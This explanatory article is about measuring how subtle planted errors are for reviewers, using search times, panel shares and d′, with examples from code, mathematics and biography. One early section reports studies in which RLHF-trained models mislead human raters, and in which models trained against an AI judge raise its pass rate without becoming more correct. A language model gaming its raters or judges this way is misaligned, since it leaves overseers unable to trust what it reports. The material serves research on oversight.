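# Measuring how subtle a planted error is in code, mathematics and factual text

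## Planted errors and why their subtlety has to be measured

A planted error is a flaw that someone deliberately inserts into otherwise sound work to test whether a reviewer will catch it. Programmers call this fault injection, but it works on any kind of writing. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, describes a study in which experimenters put nine major and five minor errors into each of three papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. On average, a reviewer found between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors. In more recent experiments, language models review computer code, mathematical solutions and factual prose that contain planted errors.

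Referees who catch three out of nine planted errors may have been careless, or the errors may have been hard to find. We can't tell which from the count alone. An error's subtlety is how hard it is to find, and without some measure of it, a catch rate is difficult to interpret and nearly impossible to compare with another.

### Terms and examples

A reviewer is any person or model whose task is to find errors. An item is one program, solution or text that a reviewer receives, with or without a planted error. The detection rate, or hit rate, is the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. It should be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of sound items in which a reviewer reports an error, because a reviewer who reports an error in every item has a perfect detection rate without distinguishing sound items from flawed ones.

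A system that catches most planted errors can also raise many false alarms. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a scoring system that releases or withholds the answers a model draws from a database. The system withheld 70–90% of the answers with planted errors that only an AI judge could catch. It also withheld between a third and two-fifths of the unaltered answers, all of which were labelled correct.

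Localisation means pointing to the actual flaw rather than just calling the item wrong. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) scored the two separately in *FindTheFlaws*. In one of their tests, expert programmers read written arguments about whether a program works. They recognised 92% of the 633 flawed arguments as flawed, but described the same fault as the reference annotation in only 60%. Some of that gap probably comes from experts describing the same fault differently. Still, a reviewer can correctly call an item flawed but misidentify the flaw, and an experimenter has to decide in advance whether that counts as catching the error.

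Three small errors help to make the later distinctions concrete. The booking error sits in a function that tests whether two bookings overlap. They overlap if each one starts before the other ends, but someone has changed one "less than" to "less than or equal":

```python
def overlaps(start1, end1, start2, end2):
    return start1 < end2 and start2 <= end1   # should be: start2 < end1
```

A booking from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 now count as a clash. If the caller supplies them in the opposite order, the function correctly reports no clash, so only some back-to-back bookings trigger the fault.

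The lost root occurs in a solution of the equation x(x − a) = b(x − a). The writer cancels x − a from both sides and concludes that x = b. Cancelling x − a means dividing by it, which is valid only when x ≠ a. But x = a is also a root, and the solution misses it unless a = b.

The Curie date is in a biography that puts Marie Curie's second Nobel Prize in 1912. She won it in 1911.

### Why researchers plant errors

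Interest in subtle errors comes partly from how developers train language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kind they rate highly. A flaw that raters miss doesn't lower the rating, so training can favour a flawed answer if it is easier to produce than a sound one, or more persuasive.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, yet raters approved more of the wrong outputs afterwards. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to judge a program. In one version of the story task, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65%. The paper calls this share the "false positive rate", but it counts missed errors, so a rise means that raters detected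 fewer errors, not that they raised more false alarms on sound work.

That result is in dispute. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and concluded that major bugs may explain much of it. Their longer account, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, reports that the training setup cut the stories off so early that the model usually lacked the information to answer. The reward model (the program that stands in for human raters during training) was not given the story. When they repaired one of the settings, accuracy rose with reward and the effect vanished, but they did not repeat the part with human raters. The original researchers reply that truncation is common in practice and that real raters have no time to check long sources either. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute the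 general incentive to mislead raters, but they question whether this experiment shows how far ordinary training leads models to mislead them.

Cleaner evidence comes from an experiment that used an AI judge instead of a human rater. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on school mathematics problems and rewarded them when a judge model approved their answers. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed near 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the pass rate did not inflate. Zhou had kept accuracy artificially low by suppressing the models' reasoning. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the gap between the pass rate and accuracy shrank to roughly 9 to 12 percentage points.

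Noticing any of this requires counting the errors that reviewers miss, which is difficult because a review that passes a flawed program looks the same as one that passes a sound program. Wen and colleagues, and Zhou, solved the problem by choosing tasks that come with an answer key or a set of tests, but most real work has neither. Planting an error gives researchers a known error to check the review against. It also has a practical advantage. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert bugs into code, and found that raters agree better about a review when they have a description of the bug.

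Planting errors makes a test less realistic. In the text-to-SQL study, the scoring system withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model had produced by itself, far below its rate on planted errors. The planted errors all belonged to eight kinds on the system's own checklist, which gave it an advantage on them, but the direction of the gap still suggests that planted errors can easily be more obvious than the errors that matter.

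### How equally good reviewers score 50% and 80%

Suppose that reviewers examine 100 planted errors in code and 100 in mathematics. In both domains they catch 40% of the subtle errors and 90% of the plain ones, so they are equally good at both. The code set contains 80 subtle errors and the mathematics set only 20.

| Domain | Subtle errors caught | Plain errors caught | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
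| Code | 32 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 50 of 100 |
| Mathematics | 8 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 80 of 100 |

The 30-percentage-point difference between the totals comes entirely from the planter's choice of errors. If s is the share of subtle errors in a set, the overall detection rate is 0.4s + 0.9(1 − s), or 0.9 − 0.5s. The planter can produce any rate from 40% to 90% with the same reviewers by varying s.

Worse reviewers can even find more errors. If the mathematics reviewers were weaker and caught only 30% of subtle errors and 80% of plain ones, they would find 6 + 64 = 70 errors, which would still look much better than the 50 that the stronger reviewers found in code.

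The subtlety of planted errors probably affects published detection figures. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first batch was too basic to tell models apart, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting a necessary sentence instead of writing a false one. On the revised set, eleven systems caught between 30 and 71 errors. Litvak did not measure false alarms.

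*ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one injected error each, and the best system found 27%. Litvak's best system may well be better, since it is a large commercial model and the winner in the *ProReviewer* test runs on a small one, but the results are not enough to conclude that it is more than twice as good. The scoring differed, because an error that the ProReviewer system spotted in its working log but left out of its final review counted as a miss. Nobody has measured whether the two sets of errors are equally subtle.

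The invented example has an advantage over these real ones because it stipulates which errors are subtle and assumes that "subtle" means the same in code as in mathematics. Nobody could fill in the table without that assumption.

### Subtle for whom

Subtlety is better treated as a relation between an error, a kind of reviewer, a time limit and a set of tools than as a property of the text. A programmer who skims the function may miss the booking error, but a single test with back-to-back bookings in the right order exposes it. A mathematics teacher knows the lost-root error well, but a pupil who has just learned to cancel doesn't notice it. A reader with an encyclopaedia can find the error in the Curie date with one look-up, while a reader without one may never find it.

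The same error can be much subtler for one kind of reviewer than for another. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) prints a solution to a school problem that ends with the sum 5 + 8 + 28 = 31. Most adults who did the addition would get 41, but an AI judge with seven billion parameters gave the solution a score of 0.82 and accepted it. Recchia and colleagues assembled 325 buggy programs that an early version of GPT-4, under one particular prompt, had failed to recognise as flawed. When expert programmers reviewed the finished collection as a baseline, they rejected about 98% of the flawed programs.

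Recchia and colleagues also spelled out the relation when they asked scientists to write subtle errors for another part of the collection. The flawed solution was supposed to deceive a person with limited training in biology, chemistry or physics, even if that person had a calculator and time to search the internet. This instruction specifies the reviewer, time and tools, all of which many descriptions of "subtle" errors omit.

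### Severity, problem difficulty and plausibility

Severity is how much harm an error does if nobody finds it. The booking error wastes a few slots in a meeting-room calendar, but it could delay patients in an operating theatre's schedule. The edit is the same in both cases and equally hard to find.

A bug that crashes a program on every run is severe, and its drastic effect makes it obvious to anyone who runs the program. If reviewers may only read the code, the same bug can be quite hard to spot, though it would do just as much harm in use. Severity can therefore make an error easier to find with certain tools, but severity and subtlety still need to be measured separately. McAleese and colleagues did this and found that their inserted bugs were both more severe and harder to catch than bugs that raters had already found in ordinary model output.

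People also confuse subtlety with the difficulty of the original problem. A proof at the frontier of research can contain an obvious slip in addition, while the lost root, a subtler error, comes from an equation that a schoolchild can solve. Even when items give only a final answer, two errors in the same problem can differ greatly in subtlety. For example, the thousandth prime is 7919. If an item gives 7907, which is also prime, the reviewer has little choice but to count primes or consult a list. If it gives 7917, the reviewer can add up the digits to get 24, which shows that the number is divisible by 3 and therefore not prime.

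Experiments with naturally occurring errors support the same conclusion. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had fifteen language models check solutions to more than 4,000 problems. The models accepted more of the correct solutions on easier problems, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend with difficulty. Which model had made the error mattered more, with wrong solutions by stronger models being harder to reject. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of frontier mathematics, three models each judged their own steps correctly more often than they wrote correct steps. Those judgments include correct verdicts on sound steps, so the result is only indirect evidence about catching errors, but it does suggest that solving and checking need different measures.

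Plausibility is how true a false statement sounds, which differs from how hard the error is to find. A second Nobel Prize in 1912 sounds reasonable, but someone who looks up the date can easily find the error. The claim that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 is unconvincing when read carefully, yet a judge accepted it.

Plausibility and subtlety are most alike when the reviewer has no independent way to check. A reader with no reference book and no memory of the date can only judge whether 1912 sounds right. Zhou argues that AI judges put themselves in this position whenever they score a finished answer they can see. In one of Zhou's experiments, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 71.9% of a set of wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the candidate answer, it accepted 1.2%. The wrong answers were just as plausible the second time, so plausibility cannot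 have been what made them hard to catch. A description of the reviewer should therefore include the reviewer's instructions.

### What a good measure has to do

The subtlety of a planted error could be measured by the minutes an expert needs to find it, the share of a panel that finds it, the size of the edit, the number of reasoning steps needed to expose it, or the computation an automatic verifier needs to detect it. Any such measure has to meet some conditions before it can help experimenters compare detection rates.

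An error's subtlety must be settled before anyone sees the test results. If reviewers miss 50 errors in code and the experimenter then labels those 50 "subtle", the reviewers will appear to catch every plain error and miss every subtle one, however skilled they are, because the labels merely repeat the result. The usual remedy is a calibration panel, a group of reviewers who measure subtlety and take no part in the test. Selecting errors by what a model misses creates a milder form of the same problem. The early GPT-4 would score zero on the 325 programs that Recchia and colleagues selected if it repeated its verdicts, because of how the programs were selected. Litvak's detection rates also depend partly on when Litvak stopped revising the errors.

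The values must also be repeatable. If one panel rates the lost root as very subtle and a second panel of similar people rates it as obvious, the rating reflects the panel more than the error. Human reviewers will always vary somewhat, but that variation has to be small compared with the differences between errors that the measure is meant to detect.

The hardest condition to meet is that a value must mean the same thing in every domain. If the booking error and the Curie date both receive a 3, they should be equally hard for comparable reviewers to find. Experimenters must therefore also decide which historian, with which library, is comparable to a programmer with a test suite. Not all experimenters attempt this. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, for instance, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) grade the "severity" of errors as subtle, clear or blatant, and say they calibrated the grades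 within each type of error but not across types.

### Types of scale

The comparisons a measure allows depend on its scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order. It shows that subtle errors are harder to find than clear ones, and clear ones harder than blatant ones, but not by how much. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts. In degrees Celsius, for example, the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 because the zero is arbitrary. A ratio scale has a true zero, so ratios are meaningful too. Search time is measured on a ratio scale, and ten minutes is twice as long as five.

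Mistakes with subtlety grades usually come from averaging them. If blatant errors count as 1, clear ones as 2 and subtle ones as 3, a code set with one blatant and one subtle error averages 2. A mathematics set with two clear errors also averages 2, so the sets look equally subtle. But if the grades express only an order, they could just as well be numbered 1, 2 and 10. The code set would then average 5.5, while the mathematics set would still average 2. With ordinal grades, it is safer to report the detection rate for each grade separately.

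In the invented example with 50% and 80%, two ordinal grades, subtle and plain, are enough to show that the reviewers are equally good, provided the grades mean the same in both domains. A ratio scale such as minutes allows stronger statements, but these are primarily about time. We can call an error that takes twice as long to find twice as subtle only if we define subtlety as search time.

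## The time an expert needs to find the error

If subtlety means the time an expert needs to find an error, an experimenter can measure it with a stopwatch. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, already uses the time people need for a task to measure its difficulty. Time also provides the same unit for errors in different fields, such as programming and history. But two experimenters can get very different times for the same error unless they agree on what to time.

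### Starting and stopping the clock

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues defined the time to find a defect in a way that would work in other domains. They planted three defects in a change of about 100 lines to an arcade game and asked 28 professional developers and students to review it. The clock started when a reviewer opened the change, stopped when the reviewer wrote a comment that correctly identified a defect, and then restarted for the next one. The researchers subtracted breaks. A complaint about sound code did not stop the clock, so reviewers had to locate a defect and could not get a fast time by guessing.

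The experimenter also has to decide who counts as an expert. Ten of those 28 reviewers were master's students. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) admitted students only if they had worked in industry for at least a year, and their 29 reviewers had programmed for 11.4 years on average.

Reviewers' tools matter just as much. Tufano's reviewers could run the programs and some basic tests, while di Biase's could only read the project in a browser.

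Finally, it matters whether the expert knows that there is an error. The participants in *First Come First Served* (2022), another code review experiment, did not know that the researchers had seeded two bugs. Such reviewers have to decide when to give up as well as where to look. Serious Science's *Quitting visual search* compares this to looking for milk in a refrigerator. You stop when you find the milk, but it is much less clear when to stop if there might not be any.

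The simplest way to measure subtlety is to tell experts that the item contains exactly one error and time how long they take to find it. Their average time is called the mean search time, written κ (kappa). It will probably be shorter than the time an unsuspecting reviewer would need.

The experts must not know in advance what the error is. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), one expert spent about five minutes on each of twelve pairs of clean and flawed programs, but could see exactly what had been changed. This measures the time needed to confirm an error, which can be far shorter than the time needed to find it.

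### The exponential search model

Some experts will run out of time, so the experimenter needs a model of how the chance of success grows with the minutes spent. The simplest one assumes that an expert who hasn't found the error yet is as likely to find it in the next minute as in any earlier one. The chance of finding it within V minutes is then

1 − exp(−V/κ)

An expert has a 63% chance of success after κ minutes, 86% after 2κ and 95% after 3κ.

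Morse (1974), in *Search Theory*, derives the formula from the way people look for an object. The eye rests on one spot after another, for a quarter to half a second each. If every glimpse has the same small chance g of revealing the object, the chance of missing it n times in a row is (1 − g)ⁿ, or about exp(−ng). The number of glimpses is proportional to time, so the chance that the object is still unfound decays exponentially.

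In the Second World War, Morse had led the US Navy's operations research group, which used this kind of reasoning to hunt submarines. Bernard Koopman brought the group's work together in a 1946 report, *Search and Screening*. The report was still confidential when a reworked version of one of its chapters appeared in *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957).

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, applies the formula from the 1946 report to people who check AI-written drafts. Suppose a draft contains an error with probability q. Repairing the error takes R minutes if the checker finds it, and dealing with the consequences takes c minutes if not. To minimise the expected total time, the checker should spend κ ln(q/q†) minutes checking, where q† = κ/(c − R) is the error probability below which checking isn't worthwhile.

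In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, which makes q† about 0.85%. If one draft in ten has an error, the checker should spend about 12 minutes on each. The checker then lets an error through in 0.85% of drafts. This share would be the same if one draft in three had an error, because the checker would spend longer on each draft. If the errors took ten minutes to find instead of five, the share would double to 1.7%. In this model, subtler errors get through more often even when the checker does everything right.

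The symbol κ can cause confusion because *Queue & AI* (2026), which models the review of AI drafts in a similar way, uses it for the rate at which review removes errors. In that paper, a large κ means that errors are easy to find.

### Experts who give up

Suppose that ten experts have 30 minutes each to find an error. Six succeed, after 4, 6, 9, 12, 18 and 25 minutes, and four run out of time. (These numbers are invented.)

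The six finders took 74 minutes between them, or 12.3 minutes on average. This is a bad estimate of κ because it leaves out the experts who had the most trouble finding the error. If κ were 12.3 minutes, 91% of experts should have found the error within half an hour, but only 60% did.

The remedy is to count everybody's time. The four unsuccessful experts searched for 120 minutes, which brings the total to 194. Dividing by the number of finds gives

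κ = 194/6 = 32.3 minutes

With this value, the model predicts that 60% of experts will succeed within 30 minutes, which matches the result. Dividing the total search time by the number of successes also gives the maximum-likelihood estimate, the value of κ that makes the observed times most probable. An expert who succeeds at time t contributes a factor of (1/κ)exp(−t/κ) to the likelihood, and one still searching at 30 minutes contributes exp(−30/κ). For d successes and a total search time T, the likelihood is κ⁻ᵈ exp(−T/κ), which is largest at κ = T/d.

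Six finds give an imprecise estimate of κ, with a rough 95% interval of about 15 to 72 minutes. Narrowing the interval to within about 25% of the estimate would take nearly 80 finds, which is a lot of expert time for a single planted error.

The estimate also assumes that the experts who stopped were no further from finding the error than those still searching. A fixed limit of 30 minutes ensures this. If experts can leave when they like, the ones making the least progress will probably leave first, and the estimate will be too low.

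### Converting between time limits

The model is useful mainly because it can relate detection rates from tests with different time limits. Solving the formula for κ gives κ = −V/ln(1 − p), where p is the share of experts who succeed within V minutes.

If 60% of experts find an error within 50 minutes, κ is about 55 minutes. If 60% find a second error within 10 minutes, its κ is about 11 minutes. The detection rates are identical, but the first error is five times as subtle on this scale. Only 17% of experts would find the first error within 10 minutes, while 99% would find the second within 50 minutes.

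These conversions depend heavily on assuming that the chance of finding the error is the same in every minute. Koopman (1979), in *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws*, argued that anyone who applies such a law should state its physical preconditions and how to measure its quantities. Reading is quite different from scanning the sea, and we have good reasons to expect the chance to change during a search.

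The chance of finding the error in the next minute may rise as the expert comes to understand the item. Di Biase and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study by Uwano and colleagues, in which programmers who spent too little time on a first read-through took longer to find defects. The chance also rises during an orderly search, because each place the expert rules out leaves fewer places where the error could be. In Morse's comparison, a perfectly regular sweep is certain to have found the target once it has covered the whole area, whereas a random search with the same effort has a 63% chance.

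The chance may also fall, perhaps because the expert has run out of ideas. It can fall for the panel as a whole even when it is constant for each member. Suppose that half of the experts have a κ of 5 minutes and half have a κ of 60. About 51% of them find the error in the first ten minutes. Most of those left are slow, so only 25% of the remainder find it in the next ten. *What probability distribution describes search?* (2019), which reviews military experiments on finding targets in images, recommends a mixture of exponentials for such groups.

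The Weibull distribution, a more flexible formula, shows how much this matters. It replaces V/κ with (V/b)ᵏ, where b sets the time scale and k the shape. The chance per minute rises over time if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. Each row of the table starts from the same result, 60% in 50 minutes.

| Chance of success per minute | Found in 50 minutes | Predicted for 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
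| Rises (k = 2) | 60% | 4% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 60% | 17% |
| Falls (k = 0.5) | 60% | 34% |

An experimenter who wrongly assumed a constant chance would estimate κ at 55 minutes from the 50-minute test in every row, but from a 10-minute test would estimate it at 273 minutes in the top row and 24 minutes in the bottom row. Lijo also tried these two shapes and found that the rule for the best checking time no longer held.

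One way to check the assumption is to estimate κ separately for the early and late parts of the search. In the first 15 minutes, the ten experts spent a combined 121 minutes searching and made four finds, or one every 30 minutes. In the next 15 minutes, they spent a combined 73 minutes and made two, or one every 37 minutes. The two estimates are close, but with only six finds, only a very large difference would be likely to show.

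Lijo tested the formula on AI reviewers, measuring effort in lookups instead of minutes. Each draft had nine financial figures, one of them wrong, and the reviewers checked them with a tool that looked up one line of a company's accounts at a time. They caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The best-fitting κ was 3.1 lookups, which predicts 28%, 62% and 95%. The exponential curve fitted somewhat better than a straight line, but it does not account for the search ending after nine lookups, when every figure has been checked. A single κ also does not reflect differences between kinds of error. Across the tests with one to nine lookups, the reviewers caught 89% of the figures copied from another company but only 44–67% of the other kinds.

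### How long people actually take

di Biase and colleagues timed both the first detection and the whole review. The median time to the first defect was about 5 minutes, and the median review lasted 13 to 14. Twenty-two of the 28 reviewers found a first defect. Twelve went on to a second, which typically took another 4 to 6 minutes, and only one reviewer found the third.

These times cover only the reviewers who found a defect, so they need the correction for unfinished searches. In the group that received the whole change in one piece, 11 of 14 reviewers found at least one defect, taking 5.8 minutes on average to find the first. If we assume the other three reviewers searched for 14.2 minutes, the group's average review time, then total search time divided by the number of finds is 9.7 minutes. The κ of any single defect would be longer, since these reviewers could succeed by finding any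 of the three defects.

Most published timings cover the whole review. Code reviews took 50 minutes in McAleese and colleagues' study, and medical reviews took 29 minutes in *FindTheFlaws*. Lijo quotes 109 minutes for experts to review professional work that takes 404 minutes to produce. Total time includes reading correct passages, writing comments and looking for further errors after finding the first.

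Tufano and colleagues' experiment suggests that finding the errors may take up little of the total review time. They recorded more than 50 hours of work on 72 reviews, an average of over 40 minutes each. In one condition, reviewers received a report, presented as automatically generated, that correctly listed every planted issue. They saved no time compared with reviewers who had no report, because they still had to understand the comments and check them against the code. If total time barely changes when someone else has already found the errors, it can't be a good measure of how hard they were to find.

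Radiology studies have timed experts looking for errors in factual text. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave twelve radiologists 100 reports, half of them with planted errors such as "left" for "right". The radiologists took about 109 to 193 seconds per report and caught roughly 52–94% of the errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a similar test by Gertz and colleagues, in which the fastest human reader needed 25.1 seconds per report.

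These times also cover reading a whole report. Many of the errors were contradictions between two parts of the same report, which a radiologist can spot without consulting anything else. A reader can't check the Curie date this way. In mathematics, the gap between total time and search time could be especially wide, since a reader may need an hour to follow a proof but only a few seconds to see that one step fails.

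### Long items, slow readers and waiting

Search time depends on the size of the item as well as the error. Morse reports that people looking for a book on randomly arranged shelves cover 100 to 200 books a minute, and that the exponential formula roughly describes their success. κ is therefore 5 to 10 minutes for a bookcase of 1,000 books and 15 to 30 minutes for one of 3,000, even if the book is the same.

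The error is harder for a reviewer to find in the longer item. But to compare the errors themselves, an experimenter can time other experts of the same kind as they check a copy without the error once from beginning to end, and report that time next to κ. If κ is 12 minutes and the text takes 10 minutes to check, length probably explains most of κ. If the text takes only one minute to check, the same κ means that experts can check it many times without finding the error.

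Subtracting the clean-copy time from κ makes sense only if nobody can find the error before finishing some fixed preliminary work, such as reading the definitions that a proof relies on. Otherwise, it can give a negative search time. For example, if an expert finds a glaring mistake halfway through a ten-minute text, the search time would be minus five minutes.

Clean copies also help correct for differences in reading speed. If the programmers on the calibration panel read slowly and the mathematicians read fast, errors in code will seem subtler than they are. Dividing each expert's search time by their time on comparable clean items removes some of this effect. It doesn't remove differences in skill, which can be large. In one of the military experiments, the best observers found targets at a rate 75–85% higher than the average observer's.

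Both copies need the same presentation, because a different label alone could distort a comparison of search times. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code by human programmers, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. The label made them look at the more complex code for up to 60% longer. The researchers didn't score detection, so it is unknown whether the extra time helped.

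If an expert takes a break while a test suite runs for ten minutes, the experimenter can log those minutes separately. Screen recordings can help show whether the expert kept reading during the run, which still counts as searching. Active time, which excludes the breaks, is the better measure of subtlety. To predict a detection rate under a deadline, however, the experimenter needs the elapsed time, because waiting also counts toward the deadline.

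### Errors that experts know at sight or never find

A more serious problem arises when readers can find the error only if they already know the fact. Suppose that ten historians without reference works read the Curie biography. Three remember that the second prize was in 1911 and spot the error after a minute. The other seven don't know the date, and more time won't help them. With a 30-minute limit, the total time spent divided by the number of finds is (3 + 210)/3 = 71 minutes. With a 60-minute limit, it is 141 minutes. The estimate nearly doubles even though the historians and the error are the same, so it mostly reflects the time limit the experimenter chose.

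*What probability distribution describes search?* deals with such cases by adding a ceiling to the formula:

P(1 − exp(−V/τ))

Here P is the share of searchers who would ever succeed, and τ is the mean search time of those who do. For the Curie date, P is 30% and τ is one minute. The experimenter can extend the time limit to tell a low P from a slow search. If κ is 32.3 minutes, two or three of the four experts who failed in the earlier example should succeed in another half-hour. If none do, this suggests that P is low, though with four people it could also be bad luck.

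The two numbers have to be reported together. In the military experiments, sharper sensors increased the mean time to find a target, because observers found difficult targets that they had previously missed. The article therefore ranks sensors by P/τ, the rate of success at the start of the search. This suits a tank commander, who has to see the enemy first, but it is a poor measure of subtlety. The Curie date would score 0.3 per minute, and an error that every expert finds, in ten minutes on average, would score 0.1. The date would rank as the easier error even though seven out of ten historians never find it.

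Letting historians use an encyclopaedia solves much of the problem, since they can all then find the error by checking each claim in turn. However, they spend nearly all of the measured time checking true claims. If the biography contains 15 claims that take 40 seconds each to check, and the wrong date is equally likely to be anywhere in the order, the average search takes 5.3 minutes. With 60 claims, it takes about 20 minutes.

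The table applies the measure to the three running examples. All values are illustrative, and the last column gives the share of experts who would find the error within five minutes.

| Error | Expert and tools | Mean search time | Found in 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking error | Programmer, reading only | 4 minutes | 71% |
| Booking error | Programmer who can run tests | 2 minutes | 92% |
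| Lost root | Mathematics teacher with pen and paper | 1 minute | 99% |
| Curie date | Historian with an encyclopaedia, 15 claims | 5.3 minutes | 47% |
| Curie date | Historian without reference works | 1 minute for the 30% who know the date | 30% |

The programmers' and the teacher's search times follow the exponential model. The historian with the encyclopaedia checks the claims in order and gets through seven of the 15 in five minutes, so the chance of finding the error in that time is 47%. The exponential formula with the same mean would give 61%.

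## The share of a panel that finds the error

Mean search time is a poor measure when some experts would never find the error, because the estimate then depends on how long the experimenter lets them search. An experimenter can avoid this by fixing the time limit and counting how many members of a calibration panel succeed. If three of ten historians spot the wrong date in the Curie biography within 30 minutes, the error's panel share is 30%. The other seven count as misses, so the experimenter doesn't have to estimate how long they would have needed.

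A lower share means a subtler error. As with search time, the experimenter must fix the kind of reviewer, the tools and the time limit in advance. Panel members must also show where the error is. Otherwise, a programmer who rejects the booking function because of its variable names would be counted as finding the booking error.

Scoring localisation requires a description of the error to compare with the reviewer's comments. McAleese and colleagues asked the contractors who inserted bugs to describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. Contractors then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a review pointed out that bug. They agreed with each other more often on this question than on whether a review was comprehensive or contained nitpicks.

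It is safest to treat the panel share as an ordinal measure, because equal differences in the share don't mean equal differences in difficulty. Under the exponential model with a 30-minute limit, a rise from 50% to 60% means κ falls by a quarter, from 43 minutes to 33, while a rise from 90% to 99% means κ halves. The share also can't distinguish between errors that everyone finds, which all score 100% whether they take ten seconds or ten minutes to find.

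### How large the panel has to be

If a share p of all comparable reviewers would find an error, the chance that ten reviewers all miss it is (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 5% when p is 26%. An error that all ten miss could therefore still be one that a quarter of reviewers would find. The table gives the same limit, a one-sided 95% bound, for larger panels.

| Panel size, with no finds | True share could be as high as |
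|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

Results in the middle of the range are even less precise. If five of ten reviewers find the error, the 95% interval for the true share runs from 19% to 81%. An experimenter would need about 80 reviewers for each error to have a good chance of distinguishing one that 60% of reviewers find from one that 80% find.

Small panels are especially misleading when an experimenter uses them to pick out the hardest errors. If 100 planted errors each have a true share of 20%, a panel of ten will miss about 11 of them completely by chance. If the experimenter keeps those 11 as the "impossible" errors and shows them to a new panel, about 20% of its members will find each one, on average, the same as for the other errors.

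The average share over many errors is more precise than the share for a single error. Ten reviewers who each check 50 errors make 500 judgments, enough to estimate the average share for the set. But if the ten happen to be weak, every share will be too low, and adding more errors won't correct this.

Reviewers do differ a lot. In the *BMJ* experiment with nine major errors per paper, which Schroter and colleagues published in 2008, the reviewers of one paper found 2.58 of the nine on average. *Keep calm and carry on* gives the standard deviation as 1.9. If all the reviewers had been equally good, it would have been about 1.4 at most. For equally hard errors, the variance of the number found is

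9p(1 − p) + 72σ²

where p is the average detection rate and σ is the standard deviation of the reviewers' individual rates. With p at 29% and a variance of 1.9², σ comes to about 16 percentage points. The average of a ten-person panel from this pool would typically be off by 5 points, however many errors it checked.

### Why hits need false alarms beside them

Two reviewers each reject 60% of the flawed items they see, so they have the same hit rate. The careful one also rejects 5% of the sound items, and the suspicious one rejects 30%. The careful reviewer is better at telling flawed items from sound ones, but the hit rate doesn't measure that difference.

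Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The two reviewers score

careful: d′ = 0.253 − (−1.645) = 1.90

suspicious: d′ = 0.253 − (−0.524) = 0.78

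The formula comes from signal detection theory, which assumes that every item arouses some suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion of sound items varies around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Suspicion of flawed items varies just as much, but around a higher average, d′. The reviewer rejects an item when suspicion exceeds some threshold t. The false-alarm rate gives the threshold, t = −z(false-alarm rate), and the hit rate gives the distance from the threshold to the flawed items' average, d′ − t = z(hit rate). Adding the two equations gives the formula.

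Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′, so we can compare the reviewers at the same false-alarm rate. If the suspicious reviewer raised the threshold until only 5% of sound items were rejected, the hit rate would drop from 60% to 19%.

To measure d′ for a single error, an experimenter can give half the panel the flawed copy and the other half a clean copy. Each reviewer should see only one copy, because comparing the two would reveal the error.

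Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used d′ to study five language models that checked restaurant recommendations. Each recommendation either met all of a user's requirements or broke exactly one, and the models had customer reviews that revealed the problem. Some recommendations came with an account of how an assistant had supposedly verified them. When the models could not tell which restaurant each review was about, they rejected 39% of the sound recommendations without such an account and 60% with a detailed one. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, mainly because the models became readier to reject, rather than worse at spotting errors. They caught at least 99% of the flawed recommendations throughout, and d′ stayed between about 2.3 and 2.7.

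The nearly constant d′ is weaker evidence than it looks, because the errors were so easy to find. A hit rate of 100% has no finite z, so Chen and colleagues applied a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of flawed items. With 285 flawed recommendations and no misses, the corrected hit rate is 99.8%, and a false-alarm rate of 60% then gives a d′ of about 2.7. With ten times as many flawed recommendations, also with no misses, d′ would be 3.3. When reviewers catch every error, d′ depends partly on the size of the test, and a real change in sensitivity could go unnoticed.

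In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found a clearer contrast with harder errors. They asked ten models to review programs that coding agents had written. The errors were the agents' own mistakes, not planted ones, and hidden tests showed which programs were wrong. Each wrong program was paired with a correct one that the same agent had written for the same request. The table shows four of the reviewers. The d′ values are calculated from the published rates, with a wrong program counted as rejected whenever the reviewer did not accept it.

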